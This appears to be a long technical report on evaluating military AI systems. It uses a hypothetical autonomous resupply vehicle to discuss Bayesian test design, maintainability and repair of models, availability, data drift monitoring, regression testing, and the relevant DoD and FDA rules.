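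The saving depends on the ten-to-one ratio, which is a judgment about how well the simulator's failures match those on the track. If the simulated images never include the broken shade that defeats the detector, 20,000 runs without a failure are no evidence that it can handle such shade. A vehicle that fails once in 500 encounters, twice the permitted rate, has a 14% chance of getting through 994 live encounters without a failure, compared with about 0.2% for 2,994. At a ratio of two to one, the simulated runs would count as 10,000 live encounters, and the vehicle would pass without any live test.

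DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods* told programs to avoid priors so strong that they allow virtually no learning from operational tests. It also required programs to explain the prior's source in the test plan and check how much the answer changed under different assumptions. For the resupply vehicle, a reviewer would want to see the result at five to one, ten to one and 100 to one. At 100 to one, the simulation would save only 200 live encounters.

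A strong prior can also hide a conflict between sources. Suppose the vehicle has three failures in 500 live encounters, or 6 per 1,000. Combining these results with the same simulation at ten to one gives an estimated rate of 1.6 per 1,000, which appears to miss the requirement only narrowly. The more important finding is that the simulator and track results conflict. Reports should therefore give the live results separately. DOT&E likewise warned against averaging pooled data from different tests.

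A DOT&E example shows how large the savings can be and where they come from. Its figures are for a requirement of 2,000 miles between failures, with a consumer's risk of 10%.

| Failures allowed | Bayesian test | Classical test | Producer's risk, Bayesian | Producer's risk, classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,940 miles | 7,780 miles | 5% | 58% |
| 3 | 5,680 miles | 13,362 miles | 5% | 43% |
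| 5 | 8,580 miles | 18,550 miles | 5% | 32% |

The Bayesian test has better figures in every row, but its consumer's risk is defined differently. A system that averaged 2,000 miles between failures would pass the 7,780-mile test 10% of the time and the 2,940-mile Bayesian test 57% of the time. The shorter test is acceptable only because earlier data suggest that the system averages more than 2,000 miles. If those data are misleading, the shorter test gives much less protection than the longer one.

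Bayesian and classical models can both combine data from developmental and operational tests. Alyson Wilson and coauthors used both kinds for the Army's Stryker armored vehicles. Either kind needs assumptions about how the two test phases differ.

### Assuming the worst about the prior

Few engineers could defend a complete prior probability distribution for the failure rate of a new detector. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that this matters most for safe systems, because a test with few or no failures provides too little evidence to correct a bad prior. Details of the prior that nobody meant to assert can then determine the result.

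Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Engineers state one thing they can defend, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. If c is the engineers' confidence in the goal g, and p is the limit they have to meet, their confidence after n failure-free encounters is at least

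c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The number of encounters needed for 95% confidence in the resupply vehicle's limit of one in 1,000 then depends heavily on the starting belief.

| What engineers can defend beforehand | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | 830 |
| 50% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | 3,270 |
| 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | No number is enough |

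The figure in the second row is higher than the classical test's 2,995. In the third row, the worst distribution puts all its probability at or just above the limit, where testing can't distinguish good vehicles from bad. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make the amount of testing feasible for a self-driving car if assessors already have fairly high confidence in the car. For a new military detector, someone has to justify that 90%, and a sales presentation isn't enough. A careful design process and a good record with similar vehicles are reasonable grounds.

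The method can also guide gradual fielding. Suppose the resupply vehicle has completed 2,995 encounters without a failure. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, its chance of completing another 2,995 without one is only about 50%, and a fleet of 50 vehicles would have that many encounters in three days. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which operators start with a small deployment and enlarge it as safe operation accumulates. Five vehicles on one route would take a month to reach the same number, so a hidden fault would probably appear before most of the fleet was in use. However, the first few units and the people along their route would bear the early risk.

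### Evidence from self-driving cars

Militaries publish almost no failure data on fielded AI, so statisticians have turned to civilian self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every disengagement, meaning each time a car leaves autonomous mode because of a failure or because the driver has to take over for safety. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyzes four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019.

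They modeled each car's rate of disengagements as its daily mileage multiplied by a baseline rate that could change over time. They tried three standard software reliability curves for the baseline, and a flexible curve that could follow irregular changes. The baseline fell at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI and stayed constant at Zoox. Pan and colleagues, including Hong, reanalyzed the same data in 2026 using monthly totals for each company.

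| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles | Change in the 2021 study, per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.71 million | 0.08 | About 0.1 to 0.05 | −2%, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.28 million | 0.12 | About 0.2 to 0.05 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.23 | About 10 to 0.1 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.59 | Constant at about 0.6 | +1%, too small to distinguish from zero |

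Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate, so a count without mileage would have ranked it last instead of first.

The studies differ on whether Waymo's cars improved. In the simplest statistical model of random events, the variance of a monthly count equals its mean. The variance of Waymo's counts was about twice the mean, probably because events clustered or routes changed. Allowing for this raised the standard error of the estimated monthly trend, a fall of 2.1 percentage points, from 1.1 to 1.6 points. Pan and colleagues concluded that it was better to keep monitoring than to report progress. Their model is cruder in that it ignores differences between individual cars, but the 2021 study had found little sign of them.

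The size of Pony AI's large improvement is uncertain because the starting rate of 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles is a rough estimate. In roughly the first 200 days, all its disengagements came from two cars that drove very little. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Zoox, for example, tested in downtown San Francisco, and the data do not include the speed or kind of street for each event.

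Disengagement counts also don't show how often a car fails to stop for a person. A nervous driver disengages the system more often than a relaxed one, and a hazard that neither the driver nor the car notices leads to no disengagement. The resupply vehicle's testers would have the same problem if they judged its safety by how often supervisors pressed "stop".

Pan and colleagues describe a simulation study in which researchers injected errors into a car's object detection and its estimate of its own position. Models that allowed an error in one module to trigger errors in another fitted the results better than models that treated the modules as independent. If the resupply vehicle's estimate of its position is wrong, for example, its estimate of which people are in its path may be wrong too. An evaluator who measured each module alone and multiplied the results could therefore greatly overestimate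 the vehicle's reliability.

Pan and colleagues consider missing field data a bigger obstacle than missing theory. Lists of AI incidents describe what went wrong but rarely how much the system was in use, so evaluators can't calculate incident rates from them. Pan and colleagues want records that link each failure to mileage or hours, the software version, the conditions, the severity and the repair.

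An army could keep such records for its own vehicles, but it shouldn't rely only on the vehicle's detector to compile them. A log built from the detector's output leaves out everyone the detector missed, unless the vehicle hit them. If the vehicle encounters 1,000 people and fails to detect ten, but hits none of those ten, its log will list 990 encounters and no failures. Finding such misses requires a second sensor or human review of a random sample of the video.

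## Measuring and testing maintainability

Reliability determines how often the resupply vehicle needs a repair, and maintainability determines how long each repair keeps it out of service. Militaries have established methods for measuring how quickly mechanics can replace a broken part. A faulty AI model has no part to replace, so testers have to adapt those methods.

### Repairing hardware

The basic measure is mean time to repair, which is the total time spent on repairs divided by the number of repairs. If mechanics spend 20 hours on five repairs, the mean is 4 hours. The measure usually leaves out time spent waiting for parts or a free mechanic, so it describes the equipment more than the supply system.

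Finding a fault often takes longer than fixing it. Many vehicles and aircraft therefore have built-in test, meaning sensors and software that check the equipment and show which part has failed. Testers measure the share of faults it detects, the share of those it isolates to one replaceable part, and how often it reports a fault that isn't there.

Suppose built-in test detects 95% of the resupply vehicle's hardware faults and isolates 90% of those. Mechanics then know what to replace in about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.90) and have to track down the other faults by hand. If repairs take 2 hours each in the first group and 16 in the second, the average is about 4 hours, but the second group accounts for more than half of total repair time despite being only about one fault in seven.

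To check such figures, testers hold a maintainability demonstration. They insert faults, for example by disconnecting a cable or fitting a dead circuit board, and time ordinary mechanics as they find and repair them. The mechanics aren't told what is wrong and have only the tools and manuals their unit would have. Testers should choose faults in proportion to how often each is likely to occur, because almost any vehicle would seem easy to repair if all 30 faults were loose connectors.

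Suppose 30 repairs average 3.5 hours, with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The upper 95% confidence limit on the true average is about 3.5 + 1.7 × 2 / √30, or 4.1 hours, so the demonstration narrowly fails to show a mean time to repair of 4 hours or less. A requirement may also limit the slowest repairs, because the average can be acceptable even when some repairs take far too long. If all 30 repairs take less than 12 hours, testers can be 95% confident only that at least 90% of future repairs will take less than 12 hours.

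### Repairing a model

Built-in test can catch some problems with the person detector. The vehicle's computer can check that the model file is intact, then run the model on a few saved images and compare the outputs with those the developers recorded. If the outputs differ, the file or the computer is at fault. A model that passes works as its developers left it, but it may still have learned something wrong in training.

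Suppose the army installs a retrained detector and, a week later, a vehicle fails to brake for a farmer carrying a large bundle of straw. The farmer jumps clear, and the army grounds all 50 vehicles until engineers fix the model. The table shows the elapsed hours for an invented but plausible repair.

| Step | What happens | How it can stall | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | A supervisor reports the near miss | Nobody was watching, and the detector's own log shows an empty track | Before grounding |
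| Reproduce it | Engineers replay the recorded frames through the same version of the model | The vehicle saved the detector's output but not the video | 16 |
| Find the cause | They compare images of people with and without bundles, and search the training data for both | Several causes fit, such as the straw, the stoop or the low sun | 24 |
| Gather and label data | A team films people carrying loads and marks them in each frame | The video is classified and the labelers have no clearance | 80 |
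| Retrain | Developers train a new version on the old and new images | Only the vendor has the old images or the training code | 12 |
| Retest | Testers repeat old encounters and stage new ones | The track is busy, or the new version does worse at dusk | 60 |
| Approve | An official reviews the risk and signs | Nobody is sure which official has to sign | 40 |
| Install | Technicians load the new version onto every vehicle | Some vehicles are out of radio contact and keep the old one | 8 |

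These steps add up to 240 hours, or ten days, of which retraining takes only 5%. Faster computers would therefore help much less than labelers with the right clearances or an official who has agreed in advance to review the case quickly.

The first step, detecting the fault, adds no hours of downtime because the vehicle stays in service until somebody notices the problem. Slow detection endangers people, but a program judged only by its downtime has little reason to look for faults.

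Engineers may have to repeat part of a model repair, which seldom happens with hardware. If one in three new versions fails its retest, and each failure adds 152 hours for gathering more data, retraining and retesting, the average repair time rises from 240 hours to 316.

The 60-hour retest also allows only 360 encounters, but showing that the vehicle meets its specification takes 2,995 encounters without a failure, or about 500 hours on one track. Using more tracks would shorten that time, as would justifying the use of some earlier results.

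### Availability

Availability combines reliability and maintainability. In its simplest form, it is operating time divided by the sum of operating time and downtime. Over 500 operating hours, the resupply vehicle needs five hardware repairs of 4 hours each. The table shows the effect of adding one model fault in the same period.

| What happens | Hardware downtime | Model downtime | Availability |
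|---|---|---|---|
| No model fault | 20 hours | 0 | 96% |
| Technicians return the vehicle to a safe earlier version | 20 hours | 8 hours | 95% |
| The vehicle waits for a corrected model | 20 hours | 240 hours | 66% |
| The vehicle waits for a corrected model and a full 2,995-encounter retest | 20 hours | 679 hours | 42% |

In the third case, five repairs took 4 hours each and the sixth took 240, so the mean time to repair is 43 hours. This mean is typical of neither hardware nor model repairs, so testers should report the two separately.

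The average also does not show when the downtime occurs. Hardware faults put about two of the army's 50 vehicles out of service at a time, and the others can cover for them. A model fault takes all 50 out of service at once because they run the same software. A unit that could operate with 66% of its vehicles every day might be unable to go ten days without any.

Availability also depends on whether the program counts idle hours as available. If it does, and the vehicle works ten hours a day, 500 operating hours become 1,200 available hours, and availability with the 240-hour fault rises from 66% to 82%. Either definition is reasonable, but the test plan has to state which one applies.

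Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, restores service while engineers work on the repair. In the case of the farmer carrying straw, it works only if the previous detector recognized people carrying bundles. If neither version learned to do this, or if a new camera has made both unreliable, there is no safe version to return to. When rollback works for half of all model faults and the other half take 240 hours to repair, long-run availability is about 78%.

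A program can also fall back on a safer mode. The resupply vehicle's backup controller, which relies on a laser scanner, could keep it running at 5 kilometers per hour. The vehicle would count as available, but a 10-kilometer trip would take two hours instead of 30 minutes. Testers should report both its availability and how many deliveries it can make in each mode.

### What the manual and the directive require

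The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI makes the program manager responsible for most of the planning for upkeep:

- **A long-term sustainability plan.** It has to cover the feasibility of building data pipelines that update the model as missions change.
- **A sustainment and maintenance strategy for after fielding.** This includes the criteria that will trigger more testing.
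- **A test, data and maintenance strategy.** Its purpose is to keep data that the system meets in the field from degrading the model's behavior.
- **Infrastructure for testing and retraining.** The program manager must provide it, along with the necessary planning.

A data pipeline carries field data to the engineers and prepares it for training. The manual requires a program to consider whether it can build one, but doesn't require it to have one. If the resupply vehicle recorded ten uncompressed frames a second, at three million bytes each, it would produce about 1.1 terabytes in a ten-hour day, which would take ten days to send over a 10-megabit radio link. Sending 1% of the frames would take 2.4 hours. Compressing the video would also help, but could remove the details that fooled the detector.

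Operational testers must evaluate the instructions and resources that users receive for operating, maintaining and supporting the system. For the resupply vehicle, testers could give a unit's technicians the manual and a faulty version of the model, then check whether the technicians can tell a camera fault from a model fault, save the right video and restore the earlier version. Test organizations must also support ways to revert to prior versions or safer modes when a fielded system performs badly.

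The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons also requires testers of systems with AI to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that tests have demonstrated reprogramming with "sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behavior. The directive doesn't cover the unarmed resupply vehicle, but the vehicle's program could adopt the same test.

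The directive doesn't define reprogramming. A contractor might retrain a model in its laboratory in 12 hours and call that rapid, although it would take 240 hours to get a tested and approved version installed on the weapon in the field. The clause refers to the timely correction of behavior, which favors counting every step, because a retrained model can't correct the weapon's behavior until it is installed. The clause also doesn't specify who must be able to do the reprogramming. A weapon that only its manufacturer can retrain could meet the requirement, even if the manufacturer's engineers would be hard to reach in a war.

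### Modules and version records

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends an open system architecture, in which separate modules connect through published interfaces. On the resupply vehicle, the person detector could be a module that receives a camera frame and returns each person's position with a score. Engineers could then replace the detector without changing the braking software, and the army could buy the replacement from another company.

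The alternative is a single model that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. It might drive more smoothly, but retraining it to recognize people carrying straw could also change how it takes corners. Testers would have to repeat more tests, and engineers would find it harder to trace faults.

Modules can still depend on each other in ways that the interface doesn't show. Suppose the old detector typically gave a clearly visible person a score of 0.9, and designers set the braking threshold at 0.75. A new detector that makes fewer mistakes might give the same person 0.7, so the vehicle would no longer brake even though the new detector fits the interface. The interface therefore needs to define what a score means, and testers have to test the whole vehicle after a swap.

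Rollback has the same weakness. If technicians restore the old detector but keep the new detector's threshold, they create a combination that nobody has tested. A version record should cover everything that affects the result: the trained parameters, the training data, the training code and settings, the threshold, the camera software and any compression. Engineers can then restore a complete set that testers have already approved.

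The record also has to include a copy of the model itself. The manual on operational testing notes that training can produce different models from the same inputs, so engineers who have kept only the data and code may be unable to recreate the version they need. The manual has test organizations use data and model versioning to identify how a model's inputs and outputs have changed over time. Versioning would help the resupply vehicle's engineers work out which update introduced the fault.

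### Who may repair and retrain

Mechanics may have the skill to repair something but lack the permission, drawings or parts. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) describes several examples that General Bradford Gering, the second-ranking officer in the Marine Corps, gave a Senate committee in June 2026. One was a control panel in the Amphibious Combat Vehicle that costs about $3,000 to replace and takes about eight months to repair through a contract. With access to an original part, the repair cycle would be less than a month, and a trained Marine could do the work in about four hours.

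Another example was an antenna mast for a satellite terminal. A replacement from the manufacturer could cost up to $5,644 and take more than seven months to arrive. Marines designed a mast that they can build in 10 hours for $10. CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* describes a similar Army case, in which a vendor charged $14,000 for a helicopter fin and an Army team took 43 days to copy the part and print a prototype for $3,000.

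These cases show that mean time to repair can be a poor measure of downtime. If one of the resupply vehicle's five hardware repairs took eight months instead of 4 hours, and the unit had no spare, availability over the 500 operating hours would fall to about 8%. But the examples come from officials who want more control over repair data and who probably picked striking ones. The mast's $10 cost per copy also probably doesn't include the time Marines spent designing it.

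Comparable figures for models are scarce. Project AMMO is a US Navy effort to update the models that underwater drones use to find mines. Companies that supplied software to the project say it cut update times from months to days. The improvement is much smaller if those times cover only retraining and leave out testing, approval and installation.

Congress has been arguing over a military "right to repair" for two years. In 2025, the Senate passed a provision that would have barred the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from signing a contract unless the company provided the data needed to operate and sustain the equipment, according to Roll Call (2025). The Intercept (2025) reported that lobbyists got the right to repair removed from the final bill.

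Both chambers tried again in their defense bills for fiscal year 2027. National Security Journal (2026) reported that an amendment adopted by the House Armed Services Committee would give the government broad rights to technical data and software unless the contractor provides evidence for an exception. These "government-purpose rights" let the government and its other contractors use and modify the material for government work. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the Senate committee's version would make companies share parts and technical data, limit their ability to claim restrictions, and let the military hire other firms for repairs in wartime and contingency operations.

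Defense companies object that they would lose control of designs they paid to develop and have less reason to invest. The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade* argues that individual cases may have merit, but that claiming rights as broadly as possible hurts both the government and contractors. Some intellectual property scholars disagree, and told Robertson (2026) in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* that the provisions would protect patents and trade secrets. In November, Newsroom America's *House Shelves Hegseth Impeachment as 'Right to Repair' Fight Looms Over NDAA* (2026) reported that industry groups were still fighting the proposals. Congress had not agreed on a final bill by early December.

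The Marine Corps cases are only a partial guide to what such a law would do for AI. A trained Marine could repair the control panel in about four hours because the work is simple once the part is available. Repairing the resupply vehicle's detector would still take 240 hours from start to finish, so the right to retrain it would mainly save the time spent waiting for the vendor. That time could be significant, since availability would fall from 66% to 34% if the vendor took 30 days to start.

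An army also needs more than legal permission. To retrain the detector itself, it would need:

- the trained parameters, or it would have to start from nothing;
- the original images and labels, because a model trained only on new images can get worse at what it had already learned;
- the training code and settings;
- computers, and engineers who know how to use all of this.

To maintain a model, the military needs more than access for testing, because a contract might let testers examine the parameters to check the developer's results without letting anyone change them. Lawyers could argue about whether trained parameters count as software and whether training images count as technical data, so a contract should name both and grant the right to modify, retrain and install the model.

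Vendors have one good safety argument for doing the retraining themselves, which is that they know the model best. An army team that retrains it in a hurry might fix the problem with straw and break something else. The vendor's engineers could make the same mistake, so every new version needs a retest, whoever trained it.

### Setting a limit in hours

Neither the manual nor the directive sets a numerical maintainability threshold for AI models, such as a maximum repair time or a minimum availability. The two Department of Defense guidebooks for developmental testers are nonbinding, so they couldn't impose one. A single threshold for every system would make little sense. It may be acceptable to take eight hours to restore a supply vehicle, but a missile defense system under attack might need to recover in seconds.

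Each program therefore has to choose its own limits. Suppose the army wants the resupply vehicle to be available 90% of the time. Over 500 operating hours, that allows about 56 hours of downtime. Hardware repairs take 20 of those hours, which leaves 36 for the model. A 240-hour model repair would then be tolerable only once every 3,375 operating hours. If faults are likely to occur more often, the program needs a rollback that usually works, and the requirement should set a separate limit for it, such as completion within 8 hours in at least 90% of cases.

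To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of rollbacks finish within 8 hours, testers need 29 in a row that each meet the limit, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The trials should include difficult conditions, such as a vehicle with a weak radio link or technicians working at night. After each trial, testers should confirm that the vehicle is running the old version with the old threshold.

Complete repairs take too long for that many trials. At 240 hours each, 29 would take 290 days of nonstop work. A program could instead stage two or three repairs of a deliberately introduced fault, as in a hardware demonstration. Testers would get a version of the detector trained without any images of people carrying loads, give it to the maintenance team with a recording of one failure, and time every step up to installation. Two or three trials can't establish a reliable average, but they can show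 that the team has no access to the old images or that nobody knows who signs the approval.

The measured times will probably be too short, because testers can plant only faults they already understand. A missing category of images is fairly easy to find, but the detector's real faults may have several causes at once, or none that engineers can identify. The program should allow for longer times when it sets its limits.

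## Monitoring in service and deciding when to retest

A fielded model can start failing more often even if nobody has changed it. Its test results describe one version under the conditions testers sampled. They become less useful when operating conditions change, when the correct output for a given input changes, or when engineers install a new version.

| What changes | Example on the resupply vehicle | How the program can detect it |
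|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Snow falls on a route that testers saw only in summer | Compare new images statistically with those from the tests |
| The relation between inputs and right answers | Heaps of camouflage netting beside the track used to cover stores, but soldiers now sleep under them | Check a sample of the model's answers against the truth, and collect operators' reports |
| The model | Engineers retrain the detector | Check the version record, then run regression tests |

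Engineers call a change in the inputs data drift and a change in the right answers concept drift. Data drift often requires more training images, such as images of people in snow. After concept drift, the old labels can cause errors, because the model has learned from thousands of images that netting means "no person". If occupied and empty netting look identical, retraining on camera images won't help the model tell them apart. The vehicle would need another sensor or have to stop for all netting.

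### Maven away from the desert

Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis program, is the best-known military example of a model being used in new conditions. Its first combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017. A week later, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data emphasized deserts, and its success rate dropped in other surroundings.

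The 80% and 60% accuracy figures come from different tests of different versions, so they don't show that accuracy fell. To measure the effect of leaving the desert, testers would have to score the same version on the same task in both settings.

In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, says the AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in 2022. The American team gathered more satellite images, pressed its suppliers for better algorithms and had models retrained overnight. The new training data included the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and the models began to find things. Manson gives no accuracy figures from before and after the retraining, so the improvement is hard to judge.

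Maven has changed a great deal since then, so the older figures are a poor guide to its present accuracy. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the wider Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. The system now combines many kinds of data. Moving its models to new equipment has still been difficult. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and trained them on images of Chinese ships, and the algorithms sometimes recognized a destroyer. But Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on these drones, partly because the software was late and was difficult to fit to many types of drone.

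### A drift test with numbers

Suppose engineers keep 1,000 frames from the resupply vehicle's acceptance tests as a baseline. Each week they compare the average brightness of these frames, on a scale from 0 to 255, with that of 1,000 new frames from the fleet.

One common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every brightness level, it compares the share of frames darker than that level in each set. The largest difference is called D. If nothing has changed and the frames are independent, D will exceed

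1.36 × √(2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.061

only about 5% of the time. In one autumn week, 42% of the new frames are darker than level 90, compared with 30% of the baseline. D is therefore at least 0.12, and the test raises an alarm.

A 5% false-alarm rate becomes a nuisance when engineers track several measures. If they track ten, such as contrast, blur and the detector's scores, and the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm each week is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.077 cuts that to about 5%, or one false alarm every 20 weeks, but the test will miss some smaller changes.

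Frames taken a second apart are nearly identical, so the team should spread its sample across days and vehicles. Three frames a day from each of 50 vehicles make about 1,000 a week. The vehicles still share the same weather, so one overcast week may set off the alarm. The change in brightness is real, but it is harmless if the detector works well under cloud. A separate baseline for each season would help.

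With 100,000 frames in each set, the threshold falls to 0.006, so the test will flag changes too small to matter. A program therefore needs to set the smallest change that deserves attention, as well as the confidence required that a change is real.

The test can also miss a severe loss of accuracy. Suppose one frame in 50 shows a person, and half of the people along the route start wearing a rain cape that the detector nearly always misses. The share of people the detector misses rises from 1% to about half. But only one frame in 100 changes, so the capes can shift the distribution of any whole-frame measure by at most 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.061.

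The test would be more sensitive if engineers compared only the patches of each image where the laser scanner detects something about the size of a person. If half of those patches show people, the capes change a quarter of the patches, and D could be as high as 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.136 for two sets of 200 patches. The test would still need a measure that responds to capes, and it would not detect the change in how soldiers use netting, because the images stay the same.

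### Checking the answers

To measure a detector's accuracy in service, someone has to check what was in front of the camera. Suppose reviewers label 200 frames each month, each showing a different person, and count how many people the detector missed. It missed 1% in the acceptance tests, so they expect about two misses and decide to investigate if they find six or more.

| True miss rate | Chance of an investigation in a given month |
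|---|---|
| 1%, as in the tests | 1.6% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 94% |

This check raises a false alarm about once in five years. It usually catches a fivefold increase within a month but could take several months to catch a doubling. Counting misses in single frames gives an earlier warning than counting failures to stop, which are much rarer.

If one frame in 50 shows a person, reviewers must label about 10,000 random frames to find 200 people, which takes about 14 hours at five seconds a frame. Using the laser scanner to pick the frames would save time, but the sample would leave out anyone the scanner missed.

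Operators' reports cost less and can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they are uneven. A supervisor is more likely to notice when a vehicle stops needlessly than when it fails to detect a person who then steps out of the way. The program also has to compare the number of reports with how much the vehicles were used, as with disengagements of self-driving cars. A button that saves the last 30 seconds of video would give engineers something to examine after each report.

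### Scarce labels, cut links and classified images

A reviewer can usually see whether a recording from the resupply vehicle shows a person. Detections from a model that looks for tanks in satellite images are harder to check, because an apparent tank behind enemy lines may be a decoy. Analysts also tend to follow up on what the model flagged. If they check 100 flagged objects and find 90 tanks, they know that the model's precision was 90% on that sample, but not how many tanks it missed. To estimate that, they also need to search some images in which the model found nothing.

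Poor communications hinder drift tests less than they hinder retraining. A vehicle can count how many frames fall at each of 256 brightness levels and send the counts instead of the pictures. Ten such measures take about 10 kilobytes, which even a slow radio can send. The vehicle could also carry the baseline counts and run the test itself. But reviewers can't label counts, so the program still has to recover some video when vehicles return.

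Cut links can also make the data misleading. Vehicles under jamming are often in the most dangerous and unfamiliar places. If their data never arrives, headquarters sees data mostly from quiet routes and may conclude that nothing has changed. A monitoring report should therefore show how many vehicles sent no data and where they were.

If the company holds the baseline images on an unclassified network and the army's field images are classified, one set has to be moved before the two can be compared. It is usually easier to copy the baseline to the classified network than to get the field images released. The army then needs people with access to that network who can run the test and interpret an alarm.

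### Why a fix can break something else

After engineers change a model, regression tests rerun earlier cases to check that what used to work still works. Learned models need these tests even after a narrow fix, because retraining can change parameters that affect every answer.

A retrained detector can score higher overall but do worse in some conditions. Suppose the old detector gets 1,900 of 2,000 stored images right and the retrained one gets 1,920, raising accuracy from 95% to 96%. The new version may have fixed 60 errors and introduced 40 others. If 30 of the new errors are among the set's 200 dusk images, and none of the fixes are, accuracy at dusk has fallen from 95% to 80%. Testers should therefore list the new errors and report results for each condition separately.

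Small losses can also add up across versions. If a program lets each version miss up to half a percentage point more people than the one before, the seventh version may miss three points more than the first. The program can prevent this by comparing every new version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

Stored images make regression testing quick, since a computer that processes 50 a second can work through 100,000 in about half an hour. Recordings of whole encounters are also useful, but only until the point where the new detector would have changed what the vehicle did. If the vehicle would have braked two seconds earlier, the rest of the recording no longer matches what would have happened. Testers can use replay to find the encounters where the versions differ, then stage those on the track first. They also need new encounters, because engineers may have tuned the model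 to the stored ones.

### Partial or full retesting

A program can decide how much to retest by identifying which claims in its assurance case a change affects. The table applies this method to the resupply vehicle.

| Change | What testers should repeat |
|---|---|
| New tires | Stopping distances on each surface |
| New radio | The remote "stop" command, its delay, and what happens when the link fails |
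| Lower braking threshold | Needless stops, plus a sample of encounters to confirm that the software works |
| Retrained detector | All stored images, then both limits with newly staged encounters; stopping distances remain valid |
| New camera | Everything for a retrained detector, using images from the new camera, plus the delay from image to braking |
| New region | The mission risk assessment, then images and encounters from that region |
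| Drift alarm, but no change to the vehicle | A labeled sample first; more tests if the miss rate has risen |

Lowering the threshold needs less testing than retraining because its effect is partly predictable. Every frame that made the vehicle brake before will still do so, and the main danger is more needless stops. Retraining can change how the vehicle responds to any frame, including those that previously made it brake.

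Full retesting of every version soon becomes impossible. For the resupply vehicle, the 2,995 failure-free encounters alone take about three weeks on one track. Maven went through 62 rounds of changes in ten months in Europe, about one every five days. Some rounds may not have involved a new model, but no single track could run a three-week test that often. A program can test several updates together as one release, although a failure is then harder to trace to its cause. It can also run regression tests on every version and allow only those that pass a full test to drive near people.

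### What the American rules require

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue after fielding. The test plan must include a monitoring plan and a list of measures to re-evaluate. Both cover changes in the system, such as new sensors or data feeds, and changes in the environment and the threat. Test organizations must enable "timely detection of data drift" and use automation as much as possible, including for regression tests.

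The manual doesn't say how soon counts as timely, how large a change is drift, or how often anyone must check. It also doesn't explicitly require checks against labeled data in service, so a program could monitor brightness every day and never measure how many people its detector misses. Test organizations must support the evaluation of changes in effectiveness and suitability caused by "model drift", which is a good reason to include such checks.

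The program manager has to write the program's retest triggers but is also responsible for its budget and schedule, and so may prefer triggers that seldom go off. A specific trigger such as "six or more misses in 200 labeled frames" prevents the arguments that "significant degradation" would allow after the fact, and the test organization can check before fielding how often it would raise an alarm.

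The nonbinding Department of Defense guidebook on AI asks whether a program has measures that support a decision to retrain. It also warns that the program will have to keep paying for test teams, tools and facilities that it might otherwise drop after fielding. Without them, the program would have no means of investigating a drift alarm.

According to the guidebook, a revised model and its data may need new verification, validation and accreditation, depending on the change. A new mission may also make this necessary, even if the model stays the same. For an autonomous weapon, the program should also plan for recertification under Directive 3000.09.

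### Approving changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a more explicit system. A manufacturer can ask it to approve future changes along with the device itself. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the necessary plan into three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test.
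- **A modification protocol.** This covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and update devices. It sets the pass criteria in advance.
- **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then of all the changes together.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent earlier version. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and not put that version into use. FDA also suggests stating what will trigger retraining, such as observed drift, and whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version.

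In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. Its approved plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of real emergencies detected, stays within a set margin of the original. A version that meets those criteria can go into use without a new application. If retraining also enables the software to predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer needs a new application to offer that function, because the plan didn't include it.

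The manufacturer must also follow the agreed method. In another example, a company makes a planned change to software that recommends ventilator settings, but defines correct answers by a different standard from the one in its protocol. The company must submit a new application even though the plan included the change. The guidance is nonbinding, but a significant departure from an approved plan can make a device unlawful to sell, and FDA can seek to have it seized.

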